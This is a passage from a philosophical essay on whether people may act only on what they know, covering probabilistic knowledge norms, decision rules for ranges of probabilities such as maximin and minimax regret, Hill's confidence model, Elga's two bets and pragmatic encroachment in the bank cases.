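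The problem may also return for ranges. Elvis could easily have been slightly wrong about where his range begins and ends, and under some rules a small change in the range would change his choice. Rich could answer that Elvis only has to act on what he knows, and doesn't also have to know that he knows nothing stronger. That would stop the regress, but Elvis may then not be able to tell which option the norm favours. Mueller and Ross are in much the same position, since on their view buying is right because Elvis's evidence supports 0.4, even though he can't distinguish this from 0.39.

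### Probabilities that are right by luck

Another objection is that good grounds are enough. Jessica Brown points out that people in Gettier cases seem to act properly although they lack knowledge. For example, the thirsty traveller seems to do nothing wrong by walking towards the mirage. Clayton Littlejohn and Ram Neta have also argued that a person may treat something as a reason without knowing it. If they are right about plain facts, it is natural to extend the point to probabilities and let people act on any credence their evidence justifies.

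In Pettigrew's example, two people watching a coin are both rightly 60 percent confident of heads, but only one knows the coin's bias. The other trusts an expert who guessed. Suppose each can pay $55 for a bet that returns $100 on heads. At 60 percent, the bet gains $5 on average, and both accept it. It seems harsh to say that only the person who knew the bias acted properly.

Moss would say that something is still wrong with the second bet, because the bettor's credence isn't knowledge. This is somewhat plausible. A friend who found out what the expert had done could tell the bettor "you had no idea how likely heads was", and it would be odd for the bettor to reply that his credence was justified. But the friend would probably be criticizing the figure or the expert, not anything the bettor did.

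The example tests only Moss's version, because Hawthorne and Stanley don't need to fault this bet. For them, the relevant probability is how likely heads is given what the bettor knows. He knows that a usually reliable expert said 60 percent, and this may well make heads about 60 percent likely for him. If so, he knows the relevant probability, and it doesn't matter that the expert was guessing.

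On Hawthorne and Stanley's version, the luck has to lie in how a person weighs what she knows, as it did for the official whose two errors cancelled out. Suppose that the errors were subtle and that she checked her work twice, so that her 20 percent credence is justified. If a colleague finds both errors, the official will agree that she can't rely on the calculation as it stands, even though correcting it gives the same answer. This suggests that her reason was flawed all along. But a defender of justified credence can say that the colleague gave her new evidence, and that she was entitled to her reason until then. Both accounts fit what the official and her colleague would say and do, so the example doesn't decide between the two accounts.

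### Permission or excuse

Defenders of the norm can again reply that people in these cases violate it but have an excuse. That reply would be more than a new label if there were an independent way to tell excused acts from permitted ones.

One possible test is whether a better-informed adviser could recommend the act. Someone who knew that the expert had guessed would not tell the bettor to rely on the expert's figure, which suggests that the bettor merely had an excuse. But this test is too strict. An adviser who foresaw that the coin would land tails would not recommend the bet even to someone who knows the coin's bias, who acts properly on a knowledge norm. Advisers with only the bettor's evidence would recommend the bet to both people. Neither version of the test therefore classifies the lucky bettor as excused and the knowledgeable one as permitted.

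According to *Knowledge and Action*, being aware of one's ignorance weakens an excuse, so a more promising test is whether the person could have noticed the problem. The trusting bettor and the official with the hidden errors are unaware of their ignorance, so they have a good excuse. But Elvis would realise on reflection that he can't measure the chance of rain so precisely. Rich accepts that Elvis would be breaking the norm avoidably if he acted on exactly 0.4.

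The appeal to excuses is therefore weakest where a defender would most like to use it. An official who knows that she doesn't know the probability must still either order the precaution or not. If both choices break the rule, and both are excused because she was forced to choose, the rule doesn't help her decide. She can comply with it only if she knows something weaker that she can act on.

### Warrant that suits the situation

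In *The Epistemic Norms of Action*, the philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposes a different rule, the Warrant-Action norm. Under this norm, a person meets the epistemic requirements for acting on a claim only if she has adequate warrant for believing it, and how much warrant she needs depends on the situation she is deliberating in. Warrant is roughly what the previous sections called good grounds, and a person can have it without having knowledge.

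Stakes are only one part of that situation. Gao (2016), in *Belief, Knowledge and Action*, reports that Gerken also counts how burdensome it would be to check again, how urgent the choice is, and whether other options or further evidence are available. This fits many ordinary judgements. An official who must decide within five minutes may act on a quick estimate, but if she has a month and could commission a cheap study, the same estimate may not be good enough.

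Gerken's rule also suggests an answer to Hawthorne and Stanley's evidence from everyday criticism. He regards the knowledge norm as a "folk epistemological principle" that people use to judge each other, but he thinks it fails as a theory of when they may act. On this view, John's mother was really complaining that his grounds weren't good enough to justify cancelling his insurance.

If a theory requires adequate warrant but counts warrant as adequate whenever the act seems proper, it can't be wrong and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Gerken tries to avoid this by specifying the deliberative context with a list of factors. An official can learn from the list what to consider, but not how good her grounds for "at least 10 percent" must be when checking would take a month and the catastrophe might come sooner.

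Elvis's case is also a problem for this rule if the rule applies to claims about probability. His evidence gives him hardly more reason to think that the probability of rain is at least 0.39992 than to think that it is lower. So he doesn't know the decisive claim, and he doesn't have much justification for believing it either. He does have a justified *credence* in rain. If Mueller and Ross are right that he should buy the umbrella, then replacing "know" with "justifiably believe" is not enough on its own to fix the rule.

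Some alternatives to the knowledge norm are not obviously less demanding. Tim Henning proposes in *An Epistemic Modal Norm of Practical Reasoning* that one should rely on a claim only if it *must* be true. His rule doesn't mention a person's evidence or state of mind, so a person can apply it by thinking only about the weather. But Elvis could hardly say that rain must be at least 0.39992 likely. Mueller later defended a contextualist account of the epistemic norms for practical reasoning in *Beings of Thought and Action* (2021), so he still gave such norms a place in decisions.

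Gao rejects all rules of this kind, including those that require only justified belief, arguing that people can sensibly rely on claims they don't believe. A scientist may use a theory she thinks is false if it is accurate enough for her purposes. A philosophical sceptic may withhold belief about the outside world and still act sensibly in it. A defender of the knowledge norm can say that the scientist really relies on the claim that the theory is accurate enough, which she may know. This reply is plausible for the scientist and would also cover an official who rounds 18.7 percent to 20. It is harder to apply to the sceptic, who won't admit to believing any such claim.

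### Knowing that it may rain

A Bayesian will say that philosophers created the problem by requiring Elvis to have a belief *about* the probability. He has a credence of 0.4, multiplies it by his losses, and buys the umbrella. On this view, he needs no further belief, so there is none that has to be knowledge.

In *Knowledge in Action* (2013), the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg argues that knowledge and credence both have a role in reasoning about what to do. Moritz Schulz's *Partial Reliance* describes Weisberg's proposal as having two parts. When a credence amounts to a belief about chances, it can be knowledge in the ordinary way. When it doesn't, the person must know that the outcome *may* happen, and her credence determines how much weight this reason gets.

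Weisberg describes two people with credences of 0.4 and 0.1 in rain. They have the same reason to take an umbrella, that it may rain, but only the first gives it enough weight to outweigh the bother of carrying one. Weisberg suggests that weighing reasons in this way can amount to calculating an expected value. The official can weigh her reasons in the same way. She and her colleague both know that a catastrophe may happen. Her credence of 20 percent makes the precaution worth 10 units, twice its cost, while his credence of 2 percent makes it worth only 1.

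This requires much less knowledge than the probabilistic knowledge norm. Elvis knows that it may rain, so he can weight that reason by 0.4 and buy his umbrella. Rich says that Mueller and Ross are not satisfied with this or other attempts to combine the two theories, because they think none of them explains, in terms of what Elvis knows, why he should maximise expected utility. One might think this of Weisberg's account because the official and her colleague know the same thing about the catastrophe but should make opposite choices, so what they know about it can't explain the difference.

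This part of the proposal also allows a person to use a bad credence. If the official draws "20 percent" out of a hat, she still knows that a catastrophe may happen, and she still gets a value of 10 units. The proposal needs some standard for which credences may serve as weights, and the subjective Bayesian requirement that credences fit together would not exclude hers.

Knowledge has a larger role in setting up the calculation. Schulz mentions Brian Weatherson's view that what a person knows determines which possibilities she must consider. The official's calculation assumed that the precaution removes half the risk. If it might remove only a quarter, she must consider that possibility too, and her break-even probability in that case would be 5 / (0.25 × 100) = 20 percent, the same as her estimate. She therefore needs some knowledge, even if she can rely on credences for the rest of the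 calculation.

### Relying on a claim in part

Schulz keeps the knowledge norm but restricts it to what he calls full reliance. Someone who fully relies on a claim treats it as a fact and ignores the possibility that it is false. If the lottery player fully relies on the claim that her ticket has lost, she throws it away. If she relies on it only partially, she gives a little weight to the possibility that it has won, so she will probably keep it. For Schulz, to have a credence of 0.4 in rain is to be willing to rely on "it will rain" to degree 0.4.

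On this view, only full reliance requires knowledge. The walker with the umbrella doesn't know that it will rain, but she doesn't treat rain as a fact either. Schulz says that she relies on "it will rain", though not completely, and that she can do so without having any concept of probability. Hawthorne and Stanley say instead that she relies on a claim about how likely rain is.

Another of Schulz's examples is a climber who isn't sure that a rope will hold. Suppose she is 99 percent confident that it will. Climbing a small rock is worth 5 units to her if the rope holds and −20 if it breaks, while a big rock is worth 10 units or −10,000. The expected values are

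- small rock: 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × (−20) = 4.75
- big rock: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −90.1

She should climb the small rock but not the big one. On Schulz's account, she relies on the rope to the same degree in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from what she would lose.

Schulz allows people to rely only on proper credences. A proper credence should be to partial belief roughly what knowledge is to full belief, and he sketches how such a credence could be safe. It is safe if, in all similar situations in which the person forms it in much the same way, it matches her epistemic probability or comes close enough. Whether it actually rains doesn't affect the safety of a 0.4 credence in rain, since someone with that credence has not committed herself either way.

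This definition is easier for Elvis to meet than the knowledge norm. His evidence could easily have supported 0.39, but his credence of 0.4 would still have been within one percentage point of it. If that is close enough, the credence is safe and he may use it, even though he doesn't know that rain is at least 0.39992 likely. He would lose only about half a unit on average from a mistake of this size, so the tolerance seems reasonable. The table shows how the different standards apply to the cases discussed so far.

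| Case | Hawthorne and Stanley: must know the epistemic probability | Moss: credence must be knowledge | Justified credence is enough | Schulz: credence must be safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elvis, relying on 0.4 at the break-even point | Fails | Fails, if knowledge requires strict safety | Passes | Passes, if one point is close enough |
| Bettor who trusts an expert who guessed | Passes | Fails | Passes | Probably passes |
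| Official with two subtle errors that cancel out | Fails | Fails | Passes, if she checked carefully | Fails, if one error alone would move her far from 20 percent |
| Official who draws the right figure from a hat | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The bettor probably passes Schulz's test for the same reason he passes Hawthorne and Stanley's. If the expert had made up a different number, both the bettor's credence and his epistemic probability would have changed with it.

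Schulz offers his definition only as a first approximation, and it leaves open how close is close enough. For example, it doesn't settle whether the official's 20 percent credence is proper if she could easily have been wrong by 15 points. An error of that size is harmless when her break-even probability is 1 percent but serious when it is 10 percent. If the permitted error depends on the choice, whether a credence is proper depends partly on practical matters, which Schulz wants to avoid. But if the permitted error is the same for every choice, some proper credences will be too unreliable for the choices people base on them.

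Schulz distinguishes a formal decision theory, on which people should maximise expected utility on some set of probabilities, from a material one, which also restricts the probabilities they may use. He accepts the formal theory, so his dispute with subjective Bayesians is mainly about which credences may enter the calculation. He thinks only "knowledge-like" ones should. Subjective Bayesians would let the official use 20 percent and her colleague 2 percent on the same evidence. Schulz would allow this only if both figures were close enough to what that evidence supports, which is impossible unless the standard for closeness is very loose.

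### How much each objection rules out

Cresto's objection is mostly to the demand for an exact figure. A commenter on the blog post *Should one act only upon what one knows?* points out that it may sometimes be enough to know whether the relevant chances are high or low.

Mueller and Ross's example also counts against requiring people to know a decisive claim, but only when the estimate could easily have fallen on the other side of the break-even probability. If the official's evidence clearly supports a probability of at least 15 percent, the example gives her no reason to doubt that she knows it is at least 10 percent. If her evidence doesn't clearly support at least 15 percent, requiring only a well-justified belief in the decisive claim would not help her much.

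Cases of luck are a problem for any version of the norm, however weak the claim that must be known. An adviser can invent "at least 10 percent" as easily as "20 percent", and two errors can cancel out in the calculation of a range. A critic who thinks the official may properly act on the result will still object to a rule that requires her to know only the weaker claim. Bayesians who explain rational action by credences alone also reject the demand that she know even a range, although they still need some account of which credences she should have. Gao's examples count against requiring her even to believe what she relies on.

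Rich's proposal is the most useful of these replies for an official who accepts the knowledge norm but doesn't know a decisive claim, because it lets her act on whatever weaker claim she does know. If she knows only that the probability is between 2 and 50 percent, she still has to decide how much weight to give each end of that range.

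## How to choose when no decisive probability is known

Suppose an official knows only that the probability of catastrophe is between 2 and 50 percent, and that a precaution is worth ordering only if the probability is above 10 percent. She doesn't know whether it is above or below 10 percent, so under the knowledge norm she can't cite either as her reason. She still has to decide whether to order the precaution.

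### Doing nothing is also a choice

An official who does nothing faces the same expected loss as one who considers the precaution and rejects it, so she needs a reason just as much. She may well know that no one has shown the risk to be high, but that isn't reason enough, since no one has shown it to be low either. Some people will think that she should leave things as they are until somebody proves that the risk is high enough, but the norm doesn't imply this.

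She does know what the precaution costs, how much of the risk it would remove and how wide the range is. She may use all of these as reasons, but the norm leaves open how she should weigh them.

Suppose instead that her predecessor ordered the precaution and she can save its cost by cancelling it. The losses and probabilities are the same as before. If not knowing the probability always meant keeping the status quo, she should keep a precaution that she shouldn't have ordered under the same rule. There may be good reasons to keep an existing policy, such as the expense of changing it, but these are extra losses to include in the calculation and don't follow from a rule about knowledge.

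The official needs a rule for choosing when she has only a range of probabilities, whichever version of the norm she accepts. Rich's defence of the norm relied on such rules, and economists and philosophers have proposed many of them.

### Four rules for a range

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler 1986) starts from a variant of Ellsberg's urn. Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also contains 100 black and red balls, but in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer betting on urn A. No single set of probabilities explains this, because people would have to think that black and red are each less than 50 percent likely in urn B, and the two probabilities must add up to 100 percent.

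Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that these people know too little about urn B to settle on one probability, so they consider several and value each bet by its lowest expected utility. This rule is called maximin expected utility. If someone considers every probability of black from 25 to 75 percent, each bet on urn B is worth $25 to her and each bet on urn A is worth $50.

They also prove which preferences fit the rule. One condition is that a person who is indifferent between two options must like a mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, if she tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B, she has exactly a 50 percent chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so hedging makes sense. Another condition is that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome must not change which of them she prefers. Standard expected utility theory requires this for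 mixtures with any third option, which rules out a preference for hedging.

The official's expected loss runs from 2 to 50 units without the precaution and from 6 to 30 with it. If she follows maximin, she compares the highest expected losses, 50 and 30, and orders the precaution.

A less pessimistic official could give some weight to the best case as well. This idea comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz worked out in 1951 which rules depend only on an option's best and worst cases, and Kenneth Arrow seems to have helped tidy up the result. If *w* is the weight on the worst case, the official's options have these values:

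- without the precaution: 50*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 48*w*
- with the precaution: 30*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 + 24*w*

The precaution has the lower figure when *w* is more than 1/6, so even an official who gave the best case four times as much weight as the worst would order it. *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002) separates the ambiguity a person perceives from her response to it. Here the range represents the perceived ambiguity and the weight represents the response, so two officials could agree on the range and still choose differently.

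The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose work on the subject began with *On Indeterminate Probabilities*, proposed a permissive rule like the one that Mueller and Ross rejected, on which an option is acceptable only if it is best on some probability in the range. Going without the precaution is best below 10 percent and ordering it is best above 10 percent, so the official may do either. (Levi adds further conditions that depend on a person's values, and these could narrow the choice.)

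Levi later defended this rule against maximin, which can require an option that isn't best on any probability. Suppose someone can choose a bet that pays $100 if a draw from urn B is black, a bet that pays $100 if it is red, or $40 in cash. Whatever the urn contains, one of the bets has an expected value of at least $50, so the cash is never the best option. But the lowest expected value of each bet is $25, so a person who follows maximin takes the cash.

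The last rule is to keep the maximum regret as small as possible, where regret is how much worse an option is than the best one available. Gilboa and Schmeidler credit this rule to a 1954 book by the statistician Leonard Savage. If catastrophe is 2 percent likely, ordering the precaution is 4 units worse than going without it. If catastrophe is 50 percent likely, going without it is 20 units worse. An official following this rule orders the precaution, because her regret is then at most 4 units rather than 20.

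| Rule | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: compare the highest expected losses | 50 | 30 | Order it |
| Weighted: put weight *w* on the worst case | 2 + 48*w* | 6 + 24*w* | Order it if *w* is above 1/6 |
| Permissive: any option that is best on some probability | Best below 10% | Best above 10% | Either |
| Minimax regret: compare the highest regrets | 20 | 4 | Order it |

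### When the rules disagree

The precaution does well here because the range extends much further above 10 percent than below it. If the official knew that the probability was between 2 and 12 percent, maximin would still favour the precaution, because the worst expected loss would be 11 units with it and 12 without it. But her maximum regret would be 4 units with the precaution and 1 without it, so minimax regret would favour not ordering it. On the weighted rule, she would order the precaution only if *w* were above 0.8.

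For this pair of options, the weighted rule gives the same answer as treating the probability as *w* times the top of the range plus (1 − *w*) times the bottom. An official who follows maximin therefore uses only the top of her range. Minimax regret gives the same answer here as using the midpoint, which is 26 percent for the original range and 7 percent for the narrower one.

Maximin doesn't always favour precautions. Suppose the precaution has some chance of causing a separate loss of 100 units, and the official knows only that this chance is between 0 and 30 percent. Her worst expected loss is then 30 + 30 = 60 units with the precaution and 50 without it, so under maximin she should refuse the precaution. This is a problem for simple forms of the precautionary principle, since people often don't know how dangerous their precautions are.

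### Letting the range grow with the stakes

All four rules take the range as given. The decision theorist Brian Hill thinks people should use a wider range when more is at stake. *Confidence and decision* (Hill 2013) describes a governor deciding whether to allow a factory near some maize fields. Experts disagree about how likely its fumes are to reach the maize, but "at most 1 in 100,000" represents their views fairly well, and the governor approves the factory. The project then falls through, and someone proposes to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. Its pollen is exactly as likely as the fumes to reach the fields, but the governor thinks both the benefits and the possible harm are a thousand times greater, so he is no longer willing to rely on the experts' figure.

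If the governor maximised expected utility with that figure, he would have to approve both projects, because multiplying every gain and loss by a thousand doesn't change which option is better. Hill uses an urn of a million balls to show how the governor could reasonably treat them differently. The governor knows that at least 990,000 balls are blue and at least one is red. His advisers estimate that at most ten are red. He can make a small bet, which wins $10,000 on blue and loses $1 million on red, or a large bet, which wins $10 million on blue and loses $1 billion on red.

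For the small bet, he trusts his advisers. With ten red balls, the bet is worth

0.99999 × $10,000 − 0.00001 × $1,000,000 = $9,989.90.

For the large bet, he relies only on what he knows for sure, which allows for as many as 10,000 red balls. The bet is then worth

0.99 × $10 million − 0.01 × $1 billion = −$100,000.

He takes the small bet and refuses the large one. Hill's model of this behaviour has three steps.

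1. **Rank probability judgements by confidence.** Hill represents this ranking by a series of sets of probability functions, each inside the next. In one example, data on a reactor part give a 95 percent confidence interval for its probability of failure of 0.0002 to 0.0005, and a 99 percent interval of 0.00005 to 0.00065. An engineer can be more confident in the wider interval.
2. **Decide how much confidence the choice requires.** Higher stakes require more confidence, and so a larger set. Hill calls the function that matches stakes to sets a "cautiousness coefficient".
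3. **Choose using that set.** This step needs one of the rules for ambiguity, such as maximin.

The official may be fairly confident that catastrophe is 15 to 25 percent likely, but highly confident only that it is 2 to 50 percent likely. If the original choice calls for moderate confidence, she uses the narrow range. Every probability in it is above her break-even probability of 10 percent, so all four rules favour the precaution. If both the cost and the loss were a thousand times larger, the break-even probability would be the same, but the choice would call for high confidence, so she would use the wide range. Maximin would still favour the precaution, but the permissive rule would allow her to refuse it.

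Under maximin, a colleague who is fairly confident that the probability is 4 to 8 percent, but highly confident only that it is 2 to 50 percent, should refuse the small precaution and order the large one.

In this version, Hill measures an option's stakes by its worst possible outcome. This fits the official's choice poorly, because it makes ordering the precaution the higher-stakes option. She could lose 105 units with the precaution but only 100 without it, since she pays for the precaution and catastrophe may come anyway. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill 2018) also describes versions that assign stakes to the whole choice, which suits the official's case better.

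### How this differs from requiring knowledge

Hill's model and the knowledge norm both stop people from relying on judgements that don't meet some standard, leaving them with weaker ones. Hill compares beliefs to tools. A medium-sized hammer is right for breaking up a bookcase, but demolishing a building takes a wrecking ball.

Confidence is much easier to have than knowledge, though. Hill sets aside how confidence should depend on evidence, so the model allows an official to be extremely confident in a figure she picked at random, and then to use it however much is at stake. The knowledge norm would forbid her to use it even for a trivial choice.

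The governor also doesn't have to change his beliefs when the second project arrives. He still thinks the probability is at most 1 in 100,000, but he isn't sure enough of that to risk a much larger loss. If he knew before that the probability was this low, he can still know it now. Philosophers who accept pragmatic encroachment might say he no longer knows it, but Hill's model can explain his caution without that claim.

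Hill's model may conflict with the view that knowing a claim is always enough to rely on it. Even if the governor knows that the probability is at most 1 in 100,000, the model may rule out his relying on that in the second decision. A philosopher who thinks knowledge is sufficient must then reject Hill's verdict, deny that the governor ever knew, or say that he lost his knowledge when the stakes rose.

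### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) that perfectly rational people would have no use for these rules, because they would always have precise credences. He admits that this seems wrong at first. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. Nothing in the evidence seems to favour a 54 percent probability that the next object is toothpaste over 18 or 91 percent. But he thinks a rational person must have a precise credence even here, because there is no acceptable rule for choosing with a range of credences.

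In Elga's main example, someone receives two offers in quick succession. Applied to rain, they are:

- **Bet A:** lose $10 if it rains, win $15 if it doesn't.
- **Bet B:** win $15 if it rains, lose $10 if it doesn't.

She cares only about money, knows that both offers are coming, and won't change her mind about the weather between them. Taking both bets earns her $5 for certain, so refusing both would be foolish. Nobody with a precise credence would refuse both, since Bet A is favourable whenever rain is less than 60 percent likely and Bet B whenever it is more than 40 percent likely.

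Suppose she has only a range for the probability of rain, from 10 to 80 percent. Bet A's lowest expected value is −$5 and Bet B's is −$7.50, so if she applies maximin to each bet separately, she refuses both. The permissive rule also allows her to refuse both, because refusing A is best if rain is 70 percent likely and refusing B is best if it is 20 percent likely. Elga reports that Levi accepts this and sees no obligation to use the same probability for both choices.

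Elga considers several ways to rule out an agent's refusing both bets. The agent could use the midpoint of her range, 45 percent, but she would then have to value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, and it is hard to see how evidence too vague to fix a probability could fix that price. She could narrow her range to 60 to 80 percent when she refuses Bet A, but this would make her more confident of rain without any new evidence. She could also plan to take Bet B if she refuses Bet A. Elga objects that the possible gains and losses from Bet B are the same whether or not anyone offered her Bet A, so if she cares only about money, her earlier refusal shouldn't matter.

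Elga later withdrew part of this argument, conceding in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that someone who follows maximin can avoid the problem by looking ahead. If she takes Bet A, she will want Bet B too, because adding it turns a gamble into a certain $5. If she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B and gain nothing. So she should take Bet A. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, also finds a forward-looking rule that handles the two bets, but then constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder for people with imprecise credences to avoid. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails if imprecise credences are a case of vagueness.

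Elga's example is a good reason not to judge policies one at a time. If the official could accept or refuse both bets together, none of the four rules would let her refuse both, since taking both leaves her $5 better off whatever the weather. The example is a weaker reason to adopt a precise credence in catastrophe. She could pick 26 percent to keep her choices consistent, but her evidence would support that figure no better than before, and she wouldn't know that it was right.

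The woman in Elga's example misses a certain gain, but a Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and people with probability ranges needn't accept one. Hill imagines someone who knows that an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black ones and at least 20 white ones. She might pay up to $100,000 for a bet that returns $1 million on black, but refuse to sell that bet for less than $800,000. The usual Dutch book argument assumes that she would buy or sell at the same price. Hill also lets the bettor's prices depend on the stakes, so she might pay well over 10 cents for the same bet when it returns only $1. Hill shows that this doesn't expose her to a certain loss either.

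### Arbitrary ranges and excessive caution

A critic could ask why the official's range runs from 2 to 50 percent and not from 1 to 60. Hill points out that including every probability the evidence doesn't rule out would often include far too much. If someone draws a million balls from an urn, replacing each one, and half are black, the results are still strictly compatible with any probability of black except 0 and 100 percent. The official therefore has to leave out some possibilities because they are far-fetched, and a more cautious person may leave out fewer.

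Hill proposes separating these two influences. Experts say how confident they are in various judgements, and the policymaker decides how much confidence the choice requires. In Hill's example, Ann and Bob have the same confidence as each other in every judgement about an urn, but for a bet of $1 billion Ann considers every probability of black from 0 to 100 percent, while Bob considers only those from 25 to 75 percent. They have the same beliefs, but Bob is more willing to rely on the less secure ones. The experts' task is also fairly simple, since they only have to compare their confidence in different judgements. For example, they might say they are more confident that catastrophe is at least 2 percent likely than that it is at least 15 percent likely.

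This makes the choice of range more open, but someone still has to choose. How much the choice matters depends on the rule. Under maximin, the official should order the precaution if her range ends above 10 percent, wherever it begins. Under minimax regret, if her range begins at 2 percent, she should order it only if the range ends above 18 percent.

Maximin may also seem too cautious. With a range of 2 to 50 percent, the official should pay up to 25 units for her precaution, because it would save 25 if the probability were 50 percent, though only 1 if it were 2 percent. Hill replies that ordinary maximin is too cautious mainly because it uses the same range for a $1 bet as for a $1 billion bet, and that a person who follows the confidence model can be bolder when little is at stake. This reply works for small choices but doesn't help much with catastrophes, where the range is widest. An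 official who still finds maximin too cautious could use the weighted rule, and with equal weights she would pay up to 13 units.

Other rules may leave the official with no answer. One rule that Hill discusses ranks one option above another only if it is better on every probability in the range. With a range of 2 to 50 percent, the official has no preference between ordering the precaution and refusing it. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, proposes that preferences are indeterminate exactly when a person's confidence doesn't match the stakes. Hill also offers two strategies for choosing in such cases, one of which relies only on the beliefs she holds with enough confidence. For example, she could fall back on maximin when neither option is better throughout the range. She can't avoid the choice by waiting for a preference to form, because she goes without the precaution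 while she waits.

### Finding out more first

The official may be able to learn more before she decides. Suppose a study would tell her whether catastrophe is 2 percent or 50 percent likely, and she would order the precaution without it. If the study finds 50 percent, she still orders the precaution and gains nothing from the study. If it finds 2 percent, she skips the precaution and is 4 units better off.

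If she thinks the two results are equally likely, the study is worth 2 units to her. Under minimax regret, she should pay up to 4 units, because the study removes the risk of ordering a precaution she didn't need. Under the weighted rule, she should pay up to 4(1 − *w*) units, provided *w* is at least 1/6. The amount falls to zero under maximin, because the study doesn't improve her worst case.

Elga notes that people who follow maximin must sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. For example, someone can pay $40 for a bet that returns $100 if a fair coin lands heads and the ball drawn from Gilboa and Schmeidler's urn B is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is red. Her chance of winning is exactly half whatever the urn contains, so the bet gains $10 on average. But if she sees the coin land heads before she decides, the bet becomes an ordinary bet on black. She puts the chance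 of black between 25 and 75 percent, so the bet's lowest expected value is $25, and she refuses to pay $40. She also refuses if she sees tails. If she foresees this, under maximin she should pay up to $10 not to see the coin. This seems a more serious problem for maximin than Elga's two bets, because here looking ahead is what leads her to avoid the evidence.

When the official gets new evidence, she has to revise her range of probabilities. A common method is to update every probability function in the set separately. But if the set is wide enough to represent complete ignorance, it may stay just as wide however much she learns. In *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, Hill (2019) proposes a rule meant to avoid this problem, under which people keep the conditional beliefs they are more confident in and give up only the others.

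A study can settle the official's choice without giving an exact probability, as long as it puts her whole range on one side of 10 percent. But the catastrophe could come before the study is finished. Suppose that a tenth of the risk falls in the months before the results arrive. If she waits without the precaution and the study then finds 50 percent, the delay has added 2.5 units of expected loss. If she can pay for the precaution gradually, she could start it now and cancel it if the study finds 2 percent. She would then have spent a tenth of its cost, 0.5 units, and avoided 0.1 units of expected loss, for a net loss of only 0.4 units. Unless she is fairly confident that the study will find 2 percent, she should start now.

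If she had to pay all 5 units at the start, waiting would be more attractive because she couldn't recover the money. Hill notes that irreversible consequences raise the stakes of a decision. Both of her options can have such consequences, since she may be unable to undo an expensive precaution and can't undo a catastrophe.

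## Whether stakes affect ordinary knowledge

Philosophers who accept pragmatic encroachment might say that Hill's governor lost his knowledge when the stakes rose. They first argued for their view using cases about ordinary facts, such as whether a bank opens on Saturdays, and the view is easiest to assess in those cases.

Gao, in *Varieties of Pragmatic Encroachment*, defines pragmatic encroachment by comparing two people who believe the same claim and are alike in everything that bears on its truth, such as their evidence and how reliable their methods are. If the view is correct, one of them can know the claim while the other doesn't, merely because their practical situations differ. Purists deny this. The difference is usually in the stakes, but some philosophers also count time pressure or the money or effort needed to check the claim.

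A common slogan for pragmatic encroachment is "the higher the stakes, the harder it is to know". Fantl and McGrath, two of the view's best-known defenders, reject this slogan in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment* (2019). They claim only that in some pairs of cases, a difference in stakes makes a difference to knowledge.

### Two trips to the bank

Keith DeRose invented the best-known pair of cases, which Jason Stanley adapted. Hannah and her wife Sarah are driving home on a Friday and plan to deposit their paychecks, but the lines at the bank are long. The bank was open when Hannah went on a Saturday two weeks ago. In the low-stakes version, they have no bills to pay, so Hannah says she knows the bank will be open tomorrow and they drive on. In the high-stakes version, a bill is coming due and their account is nearly empty. Sarah points out that banks do change their hours, and Hannah admits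 that she doesn't know the bank will be open.

Both of Hannah's remarks seem right. This gives an argument for encroachment:

1. In the low-stakes case, Hannah knows that the bank will be open.
2. In the high-stakes case, she doesn't know this.
3. The two cases differ only in practical matters.
4. So practical matters help determine what a person knows.

A sceptic can deny premise 1, but would then have to deny most everyday knowledge. Many purists deny premise 2 and hold that Hannah does know but has become too cautious to say so.

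Premise 3 is doubtful too, because Sarah mentions that banks change their hours only in the high-stakes version. This may have lowered Hannah's confidence, and a person who no longer believes something doesn't know it. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel argues that high stakes call for more thorough evidence gathering, which she considers compatible with purism. *A Remark on the Bank Cases* objects separately that such examples are ambiguous about which claim the person is supposed to know.

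Defenders of encroachment can remove the worry about confidence by supposing that Hannah has no idea how much depends on the deposit, so she is equally confident in both cases. Stanley thinks she still lacks knowledge when the stakes are high, but Fantl and McGrath disagree. They think stakes affect knowledge by affecting whether a belief is justified, and that facts a person has no way of knowing can't affect justification.

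A third case from Stanley is harder for his view to explain. Hannah, who has a payment coming due, phones Bill, who has nothing at stake. He tells her that the bank was open when he went there on a Saturday two weeks ago. Hannah tells Sarah that Bill doesn't know it will be open this Saturday. She seems to be right, but on Stanley's view Bill does know, because the stakes that matter are Bill's, not Hannah's. Blome-Tillmann reports in *Impurism, Pragmatic Encroachment, and the Argument from Principles* that, for this reason, defenders of encroachment play down such intuitions and rely mostly on an argument about how knowledge is connected to action.

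### From knowing to relying

Suppose that, given Hannah's evidence, there is a 2 percent chance that the bank will be closed on Saturday. Waiting in line today costs her 1 unit. Missing the deposit costs 10 units in the low-stakes case and 1,000 in the high-stakes case. If she drives home, her expected loss is

- low stakes: 0.02 × 10 = 0.2
- high stakes: 0.02 × 1,000 = 20

She should drive home in the low-stakes case and wait in line in the high-stakes case. If she were certain that the bank would be open, she should drive home in both cases. Her lack of certainty therefore affects what she should do only when the stakes are high. In the terms Fantl and McGrath used in their early work, her evidence is "practically adequate" only in the low-stakes case.

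Their argument combines this observation with two general principles.

1. A person can know something even though there is a small chance, given her evidence, that it is false.
2. If a person knows something, her evidence for it is good enough for her to rely on it.
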